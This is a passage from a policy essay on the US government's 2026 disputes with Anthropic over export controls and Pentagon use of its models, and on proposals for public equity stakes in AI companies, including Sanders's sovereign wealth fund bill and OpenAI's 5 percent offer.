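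The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the concern, and that the government feared the wrong people would gain access to the models' abilities. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and didn't justify such a broad restriction. Most of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

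The Commerce Department retreated in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organizations. Its letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), says that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these models. On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls completely. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the department's assessment of the risk that the models "now presented". Fable 5 was back online by July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

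In June the government was probably worried that the model might help criminals or foreign spies hack, so the Fable 5 order is only weak evidence that Washington thinks AGI's strategic value comes from military power. It is better evidence of how much control the government already has over AI companies. Officials had no general power to approve a model before release, but a rule about foreigners had the same effect because the company could comply only by also cutting off American customers, whom the order still allowed to use the model.

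A long restriction would have harmed the United States as well as Anthropic. AI labs rely heavily on foreign researchers and increasingly use their newest models to develop the next ones. A lab whose foreign staff couldn't use its best model would fall behind its competitors, much as it might if the government took it over and some researchers quit.

### Voluntary measures around the two disputes

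Trump signed the executive order on voluntary access before release ten days before the Fable 5 order. Officials had withdrawn an earlier draft in late May and issued a slightly modified version, after a disagreement within the administration over how closely the government should be involved with the labs. The National Security Agency runs the testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

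The Fable 5 order must have made "voluntary" review seem less optional to labs, because it showed that the government can remove a product from the market in an evening. That gives companies good reason to show officials their next models early. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation before major launches, regardless of the executive order's terms. If they are right, the United States has something close to a review system, but no law defines what reviewers should look for, how long they can take, or how a company can appeal.

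The later measures were also voluntary or vague. On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, Anthropic and five other technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord's terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. On October 4, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". A single office might at least settle who is in charge, after Amazon, intelligence officials, the Commerce Department and the White House seem to have improvised the procedure in June.

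Through November, none of these measures gave the government a share of any lab, though Trump separately expressed interest in public stakes in June. Anthropic, which the Pentagon still called a supply chain risk, listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19 after raising about $81 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, and was worth almost $2 trillion.

### Whether these were steps toward a takeover

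The Cairo Review describes the events of 2026 as early steps on a path that could end in nationalization. On this view, the government first demands information, then requires its permission for deployment, and then brings labs into classified work with government priority over their computing power. It takes ownership only if these steps fail or a crisis intervenes. The Fable 5 order fits the second stage. The Cairo Review also cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" of artificial superintelligence, but treats this as a sign of contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

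Events don't fit this account very well. If the government were moving steadily toward control, it would probably have kept some of the June restrictions, yet it withdrew them all in under three weeks. The Pentagon also expelled Anthropic from its systems, which is the opposite of taking over a lab. A government that considered Claude indispensable would have tried much harder to keep it. The Cairo Review itself considers it more likely that labs will stay private and operate like defense contractors.

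Another reading is that these measures substitute for a takeover, because they give the government what it wants without having to compensate shareholders or run a company. Buying Anthropic would have let Hegseth abolish the two limits, but he could also get models from other companies. The armed forces protected themselves similarly when they required a second supplier for each chip. With Fable 5, the government got a promise of cooperation on future releases after 18 days.

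Mythos is the best evidence for this reading. Soon after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April, Amodei was discussing collaboration with senior White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using the model. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Michael, who had called Anthropic hostile in March, told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". So when Anthropic had something the government badly wanted, officials negotiated for access. But Lin's March injunction had also blocked the ban, which may have made them more conciliatory.

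The third reading is that the Pentagon dispute was mainly about contract terms and that politics made it worse. OpenAI's experience supports this. On July 8 OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon accepted those terms from OpenAI, the substance of Anthropic's limits can't fully explain the blacklisting. The wording may differ in ways that matter, and Amodei told his staff in February that OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater". But Hegseth and Trump also publicly attacked Anthropic's politics, and Lin concluded that they wanted to make an example of the company.

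The two sides did still disagree about how Claude could be used. In November, Michael said that Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits Lin described, which suggests that the sides may never have agreed on what the limits covered. The government's response was also very unusual. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through normal procurement rules but instead used a rarely invoked law to end it immediately.

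Politics and a bad negotiation probably explain the blacklisting better than a plan to control AI does. They explain the Fable 5 restriction less well, because concern about Fable 5 reportedly began with Amazon and intelligence reviewers, and the restriction ended after a new risk assessment. It looks more like the government lacked the power to review releases and used the closest available law instead.

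Neither episode shows a government pursuing AI's economic value. In both, officials were prepared to damage a successful American company, and in June they also interrupted its customers' businesses. Economic concerns may have helped end the June restriction, but Lutnick cited only the security risk in his statement.

Neither court gave the government power to force a lab to work for it. Even if the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, it lets the Pentagon reject Claude but not use it against Anthropic's wishes. That was enough in 2026 because other companies sold models nearly as good. If only one lab had a decisive military capability and refused to let the government use it, rejecting the lab's product would not get the government that capability. To compel the lab, the president would have to test the Defense Production Act in court or ask Congress for a new law, and taking over the lab would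 give the government something it could not buy from a competitor.

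## Public stakes in AI companies: the proposals of 2026

While the Pentagon and the Commerce Department fought Anthropic over who could use its models and for what, some politicians wanted a share of the industry's money. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of every large AI company, and President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had proposed a public fund in April.

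A share usually gives its owner a right to income, from dividends or from selling the share, and a right to control, through votes and sometimes board seats. A government can take either right without the other, and the Trump administration has taken each on its own.

### Intel, U.S. Steel and Nvidia

In August 2025 the US government got 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) explains that the administration has often taken shares in return for federal money originally meant to come with no ownership attached. Intel announced that the stake would be passive, with no board seat, and that the government would vote with the board on most matters. The government also got the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. That gives the other shareholders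 a reason to keep the business, even though the government can't order them to.

The stake has done very well as an investment. It was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

At U.S. Steel the government did the reverse. Its golden share lets it veto some corporate decisions but pays it nothing.

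Nvidia's case shows that a government can get income and influence from a company without owning shares in it. Under a January 2026 rule, companies that get permission to sell certain AI chips to China must give the US government part of the proceeds, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* puts at an estimated 15 to 20 percent. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him, allegedly because the White House lobbied hard for his return. Trump then said it was probably not too late for the government to buy into the company. By early December he was reportedly weighing a stake, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, although he had worried aloud that it might expose the government to charges of insider trading. The worry is reasonable because officials know about export decisions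 before investors do.

### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's 5 percent

On June 5 Trump told reporters that the government might take direct stakes in the leading labs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He talked about giving "pieces" of the companies to the public, and TechSpot reported that the discussions were about companies donating shares rather than the government buying them. The White House didn't say how much it wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares toward Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Both ideas concern what to do with the money, and neither requires the government to run a lab.

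The remarks surprised some of the companies. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks with the government told the Washington Examiner that the company had not discussed equity (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*).

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The company calls this and the paper's other proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed a more specific version. According to Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026), each of the leading American AI companies would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund modeled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. The reported proposal would share financial gains but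 included no board seats or special votes. It might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the other companies supported it.

By early December the companies had announced no such deal. OpenAI's own follow-up was modest. In August it gave grants to 14 outside projects to test and build on its policy ideas, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

In October, Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, subject to stockholders' approval, as AP's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports. The pledge was worth nearly $100 billion at the company's November valuation. But the government would get none of the income and have no say in how the fund spent it, and Anthropic had yet to explain who would benefit.

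### What 5 percent adds to a tax

A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1.4 trillion is worth $70 billion. If a fund paid out 5 percent of that $70 billion every year, each American would get about $10 a year.

The government already takes 21 percent of the company's taxable profit through the federal corporate tax. Suppose that profit is $50 billion. The company pays $10.5 billion in tax and has $39.5 billion left, so the owner of a 5 percent stake has a claim on about $2 billion. Congress could collect the same $2 billion by raising the company's tax rate from 21 to about 25 percent. By the same arithmetic, a 50 percent stake is like a tax rate of about 60 percent.

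A stake captures some gains that taxes miss, such as a rise in the value of a lab that reports no profit. But to get money it can spend, the government has to wait for dividends or sell the shares, and once it sells them it has no further claim on the company.

A 5 percent stake would also give the government very little control, especially at OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation controls the company. It could gain far more control by regulating the companies.

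A public stake might have a bigger effect on the government's own behavior. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a government is supposed to referee between companies and shouldn't own part of a team. However, the government already gains more from a lab's success through the 21 percent tax on profits than it would from a 5 percent stake. That tax applies to every company, whereas if the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it would profit when OpenAI took Anthropic's customers. That bias would disappear if all the leading labs contributed stakes, as OpenAI suggested, though officials might still favor them over newcomers.

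OpenAI probably expects something in return for giving away $70 billion of its shareholders' property. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that close ties to the government could protect the company from regulation, and that the government might feel obliged to rescue a company it partly owned. If the stake led officials to drop a useful safety rule or bail out a failing lab, the public could easily lose more than it gained.

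### Sanders's bill

Sanders wants much more money than Trump or OpenAI has proposed, and he also wants control. Under his Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI chips, large models or advanced robotics would owe a tax payable only in new shares. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and hand them over. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company, with no compensation. Britain, by contrast, paid shareholders the market price when it nationalized electricity.

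The new shares would have to match every class of shares the company already had. The founders of some technology companies hold special shares with extra votes. The public fund would receive as many of those as the founders own, so it would have half the votes as well as half the equity.

The fund would have close to operating control of each company. With half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority, and it could usually pass its own proposals because some private shareholders don't vote. The president would nominate an independent seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would cast the fund's votes and put as many directors on each board as those votes allowed. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where that hurt the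 company's other owners.

Sanders told AP that the public needs "a significant seat at the table", and he says Americans must be able to slow AI down. But his bill would make a general slowdown difficult, because it forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. If the commission slowed one lab at a time, customers could move to the others. A law that applied to every lab would work better and wouldn't require the government to own any of them.

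The ban on coordination is justified because an owner of half of two labs gains little, and may lose money, when one cuts its prices to win customers from the other. In *An End to AI Competition*, American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the fund's directors on every board have the same goals. It also expects companies to use those directors to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

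The tax would apply again whenever a company issued shares. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion by selling new shares at a fair price. The fund would get an equal number for free, so it would still own half of a company now worth $10 billion more. Its stake would gain $5 billion at the expense of the existing private owners. Labs that spend more than they earn would find it much harder to raise money by selling shares, and would probably borrow instead. The tax would also apply to shares given to employees, which would make it more expensive to pay researchers in stock.

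Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since a 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, shared among about 340 million Americans. But the bill doesn't require the fund to sell any shares. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends on half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, more than the entire S&P 500 paid in 2024. Some of the labs still lose money, so the first payments would probably be much smaller unless the commission sold shares and gave up some of its votes.

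Companies with other businesses would also have 90 days to separate them from AI. Google's parent company, for example, seems very unlikely to meet that deadline.

The bill has made little progress. In mid-August, BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed that the bill had one sponsor and was with the Senate Finance Committee. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, so Sanders may find more support, but Trump could still veto a new version. Some Democrats have been more interested in investigating the stakes the administration already holds.

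| Claim | Income | Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every large AI company | Half the votes, plus board seats | About to expire in committee |
| Trump's June remarks | Amount unspecified | Unspecified | No plan published |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5 percent of each leading lab | None reported | No deal announced |
| Anthropic's fund | None for the government | None for the government | Pledged in October |
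| Intel | 9.9 percent | No board seat, limited voting freedom | In force |
| U.S. Steel | None | Veto over some decisions | In force |

### The argument over full ownership

Some writers on the left think Sanders's bill doesn't go far enough. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict AI will devastate livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. This is a good reply to those executives, but it shows only that the public has a claim on the gains, which a tax could also satisfy.

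Jacobin also published an opposing socialist view. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a tool for cheapening labor and concentrating power, and concludes that changing its owner wouldn't alter that. The conclusion is too strong, because a public owner could choose to develop different products. But a fund that depended on AI profits to pay its dividends would have an incentive to favor replacing workers, since much of the profit might come from doing so.

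Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, suggest a government takeover if private investors lose confidence in the labs. The government could then buy them cheaply, but labs that investors had abandoned probably wouldn't be producing much income. The appeal is control, which Schneier and Sanders want so that models reflect democratic values instead of corporate profits. Investors certainly hadn't lost confidence in Anthropic when it listed its shares in November.

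In October the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman also called for full nationalization. He bases his case partly on AI's role as a weapon, so it is weak evidence of how much control people would demand for economic reasons alone.

The R Street Institute argues against government control. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also warned against nationalization and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Opponents of state ownership thus include people close to Trump, who has himself bought into dozens of companies.

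### What the money is for

People who want public stakes have several aims, most of which don't require control of the companies. Sanders, for example, argues that the public should share the gains from a technology trained on everyone's writing, and a tax or nonvoting shares would be enough for that.

Replacing lost wages is harder. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* defends OpenAI's fund on the grounds that wealth will increasingly go to whoever owns the machines. A stake is a sensible hedge because it should gain value if AI companies take over people's work. But Americans earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so even Sanders's $350 billion would replace less than 3 percent of that. The hedge could also fail if cheap open-weight models drove prices down. Workers might then lose their jobs while AI labs earned very little, and most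 of the gain would go to the businesses that used AI and to their customers. A fund that owned shares across the economy would protect people better than one that owned only AI companies.

Security was a major motive for the government's stake in Intel, because it wanted chips made in the United States, but security has been less prominent in the proposals for AI labs. The Trump administration may care more about bargaining power. The Decoder points out that the administration could use stakes to gain more influence over the industry without going through Congress. Yet the Fable 5 order showed that the administration could already control a lab's products without owning shares.

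AI's economic value has therefore led an unlikely mix of people to demand a share of the income, but far fewer want to run the companies. Sanders is the main exception, and he wants control chiefly to protect workers and the public from AI. These proposals are about how Americans should divide the gains among themselves, which would matter even if every country had equally good AI. None of them depends on the idea that public ownership would help the United States grow faster than its rivals.
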